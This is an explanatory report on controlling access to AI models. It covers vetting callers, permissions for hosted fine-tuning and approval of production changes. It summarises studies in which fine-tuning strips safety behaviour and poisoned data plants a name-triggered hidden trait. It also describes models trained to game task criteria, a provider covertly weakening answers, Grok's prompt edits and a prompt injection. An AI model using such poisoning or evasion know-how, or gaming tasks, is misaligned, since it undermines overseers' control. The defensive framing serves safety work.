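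Anthropic and OpenAI both limit approval to an organisation's internal security work by default, and Anthropic recommends that customers keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's console, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI says Daybreak is off by default and someone has to turn it on for a request, much as Ana left her more powerful role inactive until she needed it. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts calls only from approved internet addresses.

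Anthropic is also phasing out long-lived keys in the Defense Access programme, which currently allows only keys that expire within seven days and will allow none from 15 December 2026.

Vetting reveals little about what people will do once approved, so by default Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. A security team working on a client's unpublished flaw may reasonably dislike having that data retained.

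### Outsiders with access to a restricted model

A release limited to selected users can also fail through people who handle the model for the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online forum gained access to the model on the same day. They reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), they guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices.

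Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said, without confirming the details, that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

If the account is accurate, the gateway worked as designed, but the contractor's permission was too broad because a valid credential and a guessed address were enough to call the model. Accepting calls only from the contractor's managed machines, and only for a named evaluation, would probably have stopped the forum members.

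### The state as gatekeeper

Governments now influence who may call the most capable models. Anthropic reviews every application for its Specialized tier in collaboration with the US government.

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the US government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

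A government may know of threats that a company doesn't, and a developer has a commercial interest in approving customers. But outsiders can't easily judge whether the government applies its rules fairly. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The 19 days in June show why a company that rents its model needs a second one that its staff have already tested, with its own access rules, in case the company suddenly loses access to the first.

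### Who gets shut out

The main objection to vetting is that it favours large, established organisations in friendly countries. Independent researchers can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access or OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Anthropic accepts one recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, as sufficient proof of a testing firm's expertise, but an independent researcher with twenty credits qualifies only for Defense Access. A firm with only one certified tester may also not qualify for Red Team Access, even if that tester is excellent.

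Foreign applicants face other obstacles. In an earlier October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic lists reasons it might refuse an organisation. It says it considers the legal environment the organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It also says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A small security firm can't change its country's laws, and its clients may face attackers just as capable as those elsewhere.

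Developers have partly addressed the objection that vetting shuts people out. Individuals can get the defensive tiers, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier get access to it while the review continues, and those refused may apply again after seven days. Everyone can still use the ordinary models to review code and fix known flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes putting that model into existing security products and giving $35 million in credits to organisations that work on open-source software. These measures bring some of the benefit to people who can't pass the vetting, but they don't help independent researchers whose work requires requests that the standard filters block.

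Opening the highest tiers to everyone would be hard to justify, because an attacker needs only one approved account and the people harmed never agreed to the risk. The case for vetting weakens if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, since the restrictions then mostly burden defenders. Developers could narrow the gap between individuals and firms without lowering the standard of proof. They could accept an individual's record of responsibly reported flaws as they accept a firm's, and let that person work under closer monitoring on systems whose owners have confirmed the test. Applicants would have more reason to trust the process if someone outside the company could review a refusal.

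## Controlling who may fine-tune the model

Fine-tuning a model changes how it answers everyone who later uses that version, whereas a caller only chooses what to ask. An organisation therefore has to control fine-tuning separately from calling, even for people it has already vetted as callers.

### The steps of a hosted job

In a hosted fine-tuning job, the customer supplies examples and the provider trains the model on its own machines, so the customer never handles the weights. Each of the job's six steps needs its own permission.

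Fine-tuning starts with uploading a file of training examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should give, and recommends starting with 50. The uploader needs write access to the store of training files and permission to read the records she puts in the file. If too many people have write access, someone with no right to train a model can still shape one by replacing the file that a colleague's job is about to read. HITRUST requires least-privilege access to fine-tuning data, with approvals, revocations, periodic reviews and multi-factor sign-in or something equally strong.

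Next, the provider screens the data. Microsoft does this automatically when it imports the file, and the job fails if the screening detects harmful content. Few people should be able to change the screening rules or waive a failure, and the person fine-tuning the model should not be one of them, since they could then approve their own data.

To start training, the customer specifies a base model, a training file and a method. OpenAI also lets customers use a model they fine-tuned earlier as the base. Permission to create fine-tuning jobs should therefore list the allowed base models. Otherwise, a user could build on a colleague's model trained on records that the user isn't allowed to read.

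After a model is fine-tuned, Microsoft simulates conversations with it and checks its answers for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before the customer can deploy it. The customer has to test whether the model performs its intended task, using examples left out of the training file. Anyone who can edit those examples or the pass mark can get a bad model approved.

The provider then stores the result, often as an adapter. Microsoft doesn't let customers download models fine-tuned for one of its hosted services, but it reserves each model for the customer who made it and lets that customer delete it. OpenAI also keeps checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each of the last three passes through the data. Customers can call these like the finished model, so one job can produce several usable versions. Permission to list or delete stored models is easy to overlook, but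 if it is too broad, someone fine-tuning a model could delete a version that another team depends on.

The last permission is for calling the fine-tuned model. If everyone who may call the base model can automatically call every version tuned from it, they can also call the failed experiments. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a list of the commands for its service, has separate commands for running a job and for creating or deleting permissions on a checkpoint, so a customer can keep most of its staff from calling an untested model.

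### Why fine-tuning is a power to modify

Cloud platforms tend to put fine-tuning in a larger role than calling, as if it were a heavier kind of use. It is a different kind of power. A model turns a request into an answer using its weights θ. A caller chooses the request, while a tuner chooses a change Δθ to the weights. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the training process as a search for the Δθ that minimises

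Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here sᵢ is the system prompt in example i, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the answer the tuner wants. The sum is small when the changed model assigns those answers high probability. No term rewards the model for keeping the refusals it learned earlier, so the training preserves them only by chance or because someone added examples for that purpose.

Quotas do little to limit this power, since a single small job can change every later answer.

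### How ten examples weakened a commercial model

Fine-tuning on a few examples can make a model much more likely to give harmful answers. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They tested it on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights are public, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0%.

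Harmless data weakened the models too. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers that many developers used at the time:

| Model and training data | Worst-rated answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

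Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as it learns something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Either way, an honest customer can weaken a model's safety training without noticing, because the model still does the customer's own task well.

Mixing safety examples into the training data helped only partly. Adding 1,000 of them to Alpaca cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. These models are now old (OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo), and the rates may not apply to newer ones. Testing after every fine-tuning job is still justified because the training objective has not changed.

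### Emergent misalignment

Qi's harmful training examples resembled the bad behaviour that followed. In 2025, however, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a narrow task, writing insecure code, also behaved badly on open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a model acts against what its developers intended.

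One countermeasure, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The model is meant to link the behaviour to the instruction and behave normally when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and others (2026) found that this and other standard remedies only partly work. The models behaved well on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the training examples.

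In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported that adding clean data to a fine-tuning set can make a model more misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples in which an assistant games a task's stated criteria instead of doing the task properly, each paired with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with clean ones, in which the original model answered similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%. Under the normal prompt it was 4.5%, about the same as for the model before fine-tuning.

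A harmless version of the experiment shows the effect more clearly. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

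They explain this with a simple statistical model. In the first dataset, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so training can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly credits the task. The clean lists have the same task without the name or the German influence, so the name becomes the better explanation. If L is the share of the hidden trait that the student shows when a prompt contains the name,

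L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀))

where nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists crediting the task and the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to about 76%.

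Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis. It doesn't explain, for example, why one of their models learned German from poisoned data alone once there was enough of it. Apart from a small image classifier, they tested only two small open models, mostly with adapters and always with data they had poisoned themselves. Whether the effect is common in large commercial models is unknown.

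Screening training data is worthwhile because it stops careless mistakes and the crudest attacks, but it does not reliably catch harmful training sets. Approving files one at a time is unsafe if a fine-tuning job later combines them, so an approver should judge the whole training set, and adding a file should require a new approval.

### Vetting, testing and limiting the result

Because screening can fail, a provider also needs to vet customers before they fine-tune, as it does for the more sensitive kinds of calls. Vetting doesn't stop honest customers from weakening a model by accident, so the provider also has to test the fine-tuned model.

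A useful test compares the tuned model with the original on the same questions. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of answers, a test of n questions misses the problem completely with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fine-tuned model gives bad answers 1% of the time, a test of 200 questions has about a 13% chance of finding none. But when the bad behaviour depends on a trigger that the test doesn't contain, the test won't find it, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help. Clarke and colleagues' tuned model would have looked almost normal under the ordinary prompt, so tests should also include prompts that resemble the training examples.

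One safety test of a fine-tuned model may not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 checkpoints from two base models and two datasets, and found that fine-tuning made safety results worse and less consistent. A provider that tests one checkpoint and releases another may be relying on a result that doesn't hold for the released one.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) proposes using an AI agent to review fine-tuning jobs. The agent can read the training data and question both the original and the tuned model before assigning the job a risk level. If it notices something odd in the data, it can ask both models about it, which a fixed list of questions wouldn't allow.

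The provider or customer can also limit where the tuned model runs. If fine-tuning makes an insurer's claims model less likely to refuse to explain bomb-making, this does little harm when the model accepts requests only from the insurer's claims software, because that software sends only claim files. The same model would be much riskier on a public website.

Filters outside the model add protection because fine-tuning doesn't change them. If a model lost its refusals, the filters would still block harmful content, but only on the subjects they cover. The filters described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) at first covered only biological weapons.

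### Inherited sensitivity

The second problem with fine-tuning is that a model may repeat parts of the records it learned from, even if it otherwise behaves as intended. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) warns that models fine-tuned on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users. For example, if a clinic trains one model on all its records, a receptionist who is not allowed to open a patient's file could get the same information by asking the model.

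Permission to call a model should therefore be no wider than permission to read its training data. If data(m) is everything that model m learned from in fine-tuning, including the data behind any tuned model it started from, the rule is

callers(m) ⊆ ⋂ { readers(d) : d ∈ data(m) }

A few restricted files in the training data can limit who may call the model. If all 44 claims staff may read 1,900 of 2,000 claim files, but only the six fraud investigators may read the other 100, then only those six may call a model trained on all 2,000.

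Applied literally, the rule can also produce a model that nobody may use. If each claims handler may open only the claims assigned to him, no handler may read all the training files. The insurer can remove names and other identifying details, then treat the edited files as a separate collection that all claims staff may read. Because rare injuries can still identify people, the insurer should check whether the model completes passages from its training files when given their opening words.

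### Separate adapters for each permission group

An organisation can train a separate adapter for each group of records, so that it doesn't have to apply the strictest restrictions to everyone. The base model stays the same, and the system loads only the adapters that match the user's permissions. If a group of records is later withdrawn, the organisation can delete its adapter without retraining the rest.

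*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this. It defines a security domain as a set of records with identical access rules. A system outside the model checks the user's credentials and looks up which domains she may access, and she can't change that list. An answer complies if any fine-tuned weights used to produce it were trained only on data from those domains. This guarantee is stronger than a rule in a prompt, because an adapter can't reveal the fraud files if it wasn't trained on them. In the paper's tests, a version that relied on prompts instead was ineffective.

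They compared three ways of serving a user who has access to several domains, using two open models and five datasets. The last column of the table shows how much the choice of adapter matters, measured as the difference in accuracy on a domain's questions between a user who may access that domain and one who may not. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of short factual questions, with each user having access to two domains.

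| Method | How it works | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Activate | Load both adapters and average their effects | 0.20 |
| Merge | Combine the two adapters into one beforehand | 0.18 |
| Union | Train a new adapter on both domains together | 0.59 |

The gaps for the first two methods are small because the adapters interfered with each other and gave authorised users worse answers, not because data leaked. Union avoids this but needs an adapter for each combination of domains that someone holds. With n domains there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten domains, although most organisations would use only a few.

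Jayaraman and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could tell which domain's adapter was active. The auditor used membership inference, which estimates from a model's probabilities whether the model was trained on a particular text. With one domain per user, the auditor scored at least 0.93 on four of the five datasets, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the fifth, whose domains were artificial divisions of similar medical questions, the score ranged from 0.77 to 1.00 depending on the technique. High scores are desirable in this test because they show that the system loaded different adapters for different users. They also show that adapters carry detectable traces of their training records, which supports restricting who may call the adapters.

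The approach doesn't support deep hierarchies of overlapping domains, and beyond a handful of domains it becomes either inaccurate or resource-intensive. Jayaraman and colleagues ran each training setup only once. The guarantee also depends on the outside system, since a user who can change her recorded permissions gets the wrong adapter.

Later work has tried to reduce the overhead. *AC-LoRA* keeps an adapter for each restricted dataset and picks those that suit the question and match the user's permissions. *SEQR* (2025) selects adapters without training a program to choose them, because such a program would have to be trained on data from every group and could leak it. *PermDoRA* (2026) tested a more elaborate way of merging adapters under role-based rules but found no consistent benefit. For a company with two or three groups of records, Union is probably still the most practical choice.

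### What providers offer, and to whom

OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, access has also required a call to a tuned model within the past 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs, but their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

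The choice of models has narrowed too. OpenAI offered ordinary fine-tuning for three GPT-4.1 models but planned to shut down the smallest in October. It offered reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards a model for answers that score well on the customer's grading program, only for o4-mini, which it planned to shut down on the same date.

| Provider | Models | Who may start new jobs |
|---|---|---|
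| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Recently active customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Customers who already used them in February 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 series | Foundry customers, as of 2025 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Business customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude | Business customers |

The first Microsoft row comes from *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee (davevoutila, 2026). The second comes from a 2025 announcement in which Microsoft offered training and testing for that series from more than 25 regions. The Google and Amazon rows rest on weaker evidence, a blog post by the software company Tessl about OpenAI's decision, so customers should check the current terms.

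Anyone can still fine-tune a model whose weights are public. No provider screens the data or tests the result, so the organisation has to do both itself. The insurer is in this position with its three models.

### The case for open fine-tuning

Customers have good reasons to want fine-tuning. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters wrote that a prompt and retrieved documents weren't enough to give the characters consistent personalities. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another customer asked whether the money spent on tuned models would be wasted. A customer who rents a base model can't keep a tuned version running after the provider retires that base model.

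Researchers need access as well. Qi and colleagues found the weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo because OpenAI let ordinary customers fine-tune it, and they told OpenAI before they published. If only approved companies could fine-tune models, outsiders would find fewer such problems. Clarke and colleagues were able to use two small open models, but their results may not apply to the large commercial models that most people use.

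Stanford HAI, a research institute, argued in a policy brief that a closed model is much closer in risk to an open one if customers can fine-tune it through an API. The comparison is fair for the model's own refusals, but it understates the controls the provider keeps, including filters, logs and the power to delete the tuned model.

As with vetting callers, strict limits on fine-tuning are harder to justify where criminals can use a similar open model instead. A provider may be justified in refusing all but a few vetted customers if its model has dangerous abilities that open models lack. For weaker models, it could reasonably let any identified customer run fine-tuning jobs, while the provider tests every tuned model and keeps its own filters in place. Independent researchers could get the same access under closer monitoring, and only they could call the models they tune.

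### The insurer's approval path for one job

Ana's request to fine-tune version 8 of the claims model, so that it stops leaving out accident dates, goes through these steps:

1. **Purpose.** The manager responsible for the claims model approves the written justification and its end date.
2. **Data.** The manager responsible for the data looks up who may read each of the 2,000 claim files. She finds that 140 come from fraud investigations and are open only to the six investigators. Ana could keep them and accept a model that only those six may call, but she removes them.
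3. **Screening.** A program searches the remaining 1,860 files for names it failed to remove and for harmful content. It then records a fingerprint of the complete training set. If Ana adds or changes a file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the job won't start.
4. **Training.** The tuning pipeline accepts only version 8 as the base, and Ana can't choose another.
5. **Storage.** The pipeline saves the adapter and its checkpoints in the development registry, with a list of the files they learned from. Only tuners assigned to the claims model may call them.
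6. **Testing.** An automatic test compares the new version with version 8, using questions and pass marks that tuners can't edit. It counts missing dates in 200 fresh summaries, checks safety under the normal prompt and under prompts that resemble the training files, and tries to make the model repeat those files. It runs three times on the exact checkpoint that Ana wants to submit.

Suppose the new version leaves out one date in 200 but more often gives medical advice that version 8 would have refused to give. The job fails even though it has achieved its stated purpose. Ana can add safety examples and try again, but the data manager has to approve the training set again because it has changed. Once a version passes, Ana submits it to the test environment and the pipeline deletes the other checkpoints, which were trained on the same claim files.

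## Controlling changes to the model in production

Once Ana's fine-tuned version of the claims model (version 9) has passed its tests, a releaser has to decide whether it should replace version 8. Production models also change in ways that are less obvious than a new version, sometimes on another company's machines.

### What counts as a change

A model's answers depend on everything that production loads or connects to it, so all of these count as changes:

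| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Move to a newer base model |
| Adapter | Load Ana's adapter alongside the same base weights |
| System prompt | Ask for summaries of at most 100 words |
| Safety filters | Let through questions about medication |
| Sampling settings | Raise the temperature from 0.5 to 1 |
| Connected tools | Let the customer assistant look up payments |
| A rented model | The provider alters a default setting |

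Sampling settings control how the system picks each next token from the model's scores. The best known is the temperature, T. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the correct digit of an accident date has a score of 2, one wrong digit has a score of 0, and every other token has a negligible chance of being chosen. Changing the temperature in a settings file from 0.5 to 1 then raises the chance of the wrong digit from 1.8% to 11.9%, which makes the error more than six times as likely.

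Companies that rent a model can get changes they never asked for. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
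- On 26 March, it released a cost-saving change with a bug. In sessions that had been idle for over an hour, Claude kept discarding its earlier reasoning. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later.

Each change affected different users at different times, so at first Anthropic could hardly tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through the API.

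Anthropic had told users about the first of those changes inside the product. It was less open in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened some answers about building advanced AI without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the only disclosure was a paragraph in a 319-page document. After criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It had estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a customer who checked 1,000 random requests would probably have found no weakened answers.

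HITRUST requires organisations to obtain and review the release notes when they upgrade to a newer version of an outside model. Release notes don't help with changes the provider leaves out, so a customer should also request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and run the same test questions every day to notice when the answers change.

### Why prompts need the same approval as weights

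The instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline. In a later, broader set of tests, the instruction lowered performance on one test by 3%. Few reviewers would have guessed from reading the instruction that it would make the model worse at programming.

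An organisation can't safely limit its approval process to changes that look important. This also applies to filters, because editing one line can remove a protection for every customer.

People who write prompts may object that they need to correct wording several times a day, and that a slow process will tempt them to bypass it. The insurer can address their reasonable concern about speed by starting the tests automatically when someone proposes a new prompt, since no training has to happen first. A second person still has to approve the result.

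### The unauthorised edit to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a review process for prompt changes, and in May 2025 someone got around it. xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, someone modified the bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies and core values.

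Grok's responses in unrelated conversations then included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions that produced such answers, including how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and what a baseball player had earned. CNBC got similar answers from Grok. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI also blamed the edit for later answers from Grok that cast doubt on how many Jews had died in the Holocaust.

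xAI conceded that the editor had "circumvented" its existing code review for prompt changes. It did not say who that was, what exactly the edit contained or how it got past the review. It announced three measures:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
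- It would set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI had received a warning three months earlier. In February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports, co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI reversed it once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should. Openness did help xAI find the problem, but only after the instruction had reached users. In both cases, one employee was technically able to change what a public chatbot told everyone.

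The measures faced a harder test at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, when an update to other code that fed into Grok restored a set of old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok began to produce antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours, according to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

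xAI staff noticed the bad answers on the morning of 8 July, so the monitoring worked to some extent, but the update stayed live until the afternoon. Publication failed. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the instruction about political correctness was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

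Reviewers who checked only edits to the prompt file would also have missed the July change, because the old instructions came in through other code. Reviewers need to see the complete text that the model will receive. The insurer's gateway can assemble that text, compute its fingerprint and block requests if the fingerprint differs from the approved one.

Publishing the prompt worked better later that month. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 had been searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt to require independent analysis, and Willison could link to the exact edit. As of November 2025, xAI was still regularly releasing its full prompts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published prompts for its own apps, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

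In August 2026, users got Grok to accuse Musk falsely of viewing child abuse material and to call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that the chatbot was repeating inflammatory text from user profiles. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads acts as an instruction. Requiring approval for edits can't prevent it, because no employee has to edit anything. Approval can cover the earlier decision to let the model read profiles, which is one reason to treat connected tools and data as part of the model.

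### From proposal to full release

HITRUST requires organisations to document, test and approve changes to AI models before deployment, and assessors check a sample of the records. It has a separate requirement for changes to the tools that language models use. The requirement for models refers to the organisation's own policy on software changes, so the insurer has to specify the steps itself. Version 9 goes through seven:

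1. Ana proposes the change and lists everything that differs from version 8, which is a new adapter and one new line in the system prompt.
2. A releaser who did not work on version 9 reviews the proposal. She can read the prompt but not the adapter, so for the adapter she relies on the training record and the test results.
3. The test pipeline runs the safety and quality tests on the exact combination of weights, adapter, prompt, filters and settings that production will load.
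4. If the releaser approves, the production pipeline signs the files.
5. Two claims handlers use version 9 for a week, then ten, then all 38.
6. The monitoring program compares version 9 with version 8, for example on how often handlers correct a summary.
7. If version 9 does worse, the insurer returns to version 8, which stays ready in production.

In the second step, the access system checks that the approver did not contribute to the version, including by writing the prompt. If the releaser rewrites Ana's new line during the review, the releaser becomes an author too, and another releaser has to approve the version so that someone else reads the last edit.

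Tests can also show which line of a prompt causes a fault. Anthropic and xAI both investigated by removing lines and rerunning the tests. Testing each line of a 40-line prompt this way takes 40 runs, but some faults appear only when two lines occur together, and 40 lines make 780 pairs. Anthropic's length limit caused problems in combination with other prompt changes, so testing lines one at a time could miss a similar fault.

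The length of the first stage matters more than it may seem. Suppose version 9 leaves out an injury in a fraction p of its summaries, and a handler notices and reports each such error with probability d. On average, 1/d bad summaries appear before the first report, however many people are using the version. The insurer then takes a time τ to withdraw it, and if handlers make R calls a day, the total is about

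1/d + p × R × τ

With p = 2%, d = 10% and τ = one day, a release to all 38 handlers (1,900 calls a day) produces about 10 + 38 = 48 bad summaries, compared with about 10 + 2 = 12 for a release to two handlers (100 calls a day). But the two handlers see only two bad summaries a day, so the first report takes about five working days. A one-day trial would probably find nothing, and the insurer would then release the fault to everyone. After its own problems, Anthropic introduced gradual releases and waiting periods for changes that might make Claude less capable. It also now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

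### Signing the approved version

Production systems use signatures to check that the files they load are the ones the releaser approved. The current open standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all of a model's files with one signature.

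The signing program first computes a hash, or fingerprint, of each file fᵢ and lists the results in a manifest M. It then signs the manifest with a private key:

hᵢ = H(fᵢ)

M = (path₁, h₁), (path₂, h₂), …, (pathₙ, hₙ)

σ = Sign(private key, M)

The signature σ and the manifest go into a separate file, so the program doesn't need to change or repackage the model. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Sigstore's software library *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) first checks that σ is valid for M, then hashes the files again and compares the new list with the signed one. If they differ, the model has changed since signing, and the insurer's production system does not load it.

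One manifest can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and plain text. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, for example, applies OMS to folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. The insurer can put the system prompt, filter rules and sampling settings in the same folder as the weights and sign everything together. Changing one word of the prompt would then stop production from loading version 9. Production must also ignore any file that the manifest doesn't list, because the library skips some files by default, such as those of the version-control program Git.

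OMS works with ordinary keys, company certificates and a "keyless" method, in which the signer logs in and receives a short-lived certificate. Sigstore's public log records each keyless signing, and nobody can delete entries from it. A company can watch the log for unexpected signatures or run a private version. Programs can also sign under their own identities. The insurer accepts only signatures from its production pipeline, which signs a model only after a releaser approves it. Ana's own signature isn't enough because it would show only that she approved of her own model.

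OpenSSF recommends checking signatures each time someone uses a model, including when they upload it, choose it for deployment or build another model from it. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key or identity signed these files and that they have not changed since. It doesn't show that the model behaves well. If Ana had trained a hidden behaviour into version 9 and the tests had missed it, the signed model would contain it too. The signature also can't protect the model after it is loaded, when an attacker might alter the weights in memory. In a March 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif notes that Sigstore's signing covers neither the source of the training data nor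 the answers of a running model.

Old signatures stay valid, so if the insurer withdraws version 6 because it leaks bank details, that version still passes the signature check. Production therefore also needs a list of currently approved versions.

### Write access outside the procedure

These steps don't protect a model if someone can overwrite its files directly and the production system doesn't check them. Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally let outsiders overwrite model files when they published open-source image-recognition models on GitHub with a link for downloading the files from Microsoft's cloud storage. In 2023, the security company Wiz found that the link gave access to the entire storage account (*38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*).

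The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Microsoft (2023) said that the link exposed no customer data.

The link also gave full control instead of read-only access, so anyone who had it could delete or replace files. The models were in a format that can run code when a user loads it. An attacker could have put malicious code into every model in the account, and people who trusted the source could have run it by downloading and loading a model. Microsoft's investigation found no risk to customers.

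The link became public on 20 July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone extended it to October 2051. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023 and Microsoft disabled it two days later, when it had been public for nearly three years. The expiry date didn't end access because someone could add 30 years to it without having to justify the extension.

Administrators had little chance of noticing. The account looked private in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and Azure kept no record of such links because users created them on their own computers. Microsoft's scanner found this link, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive.

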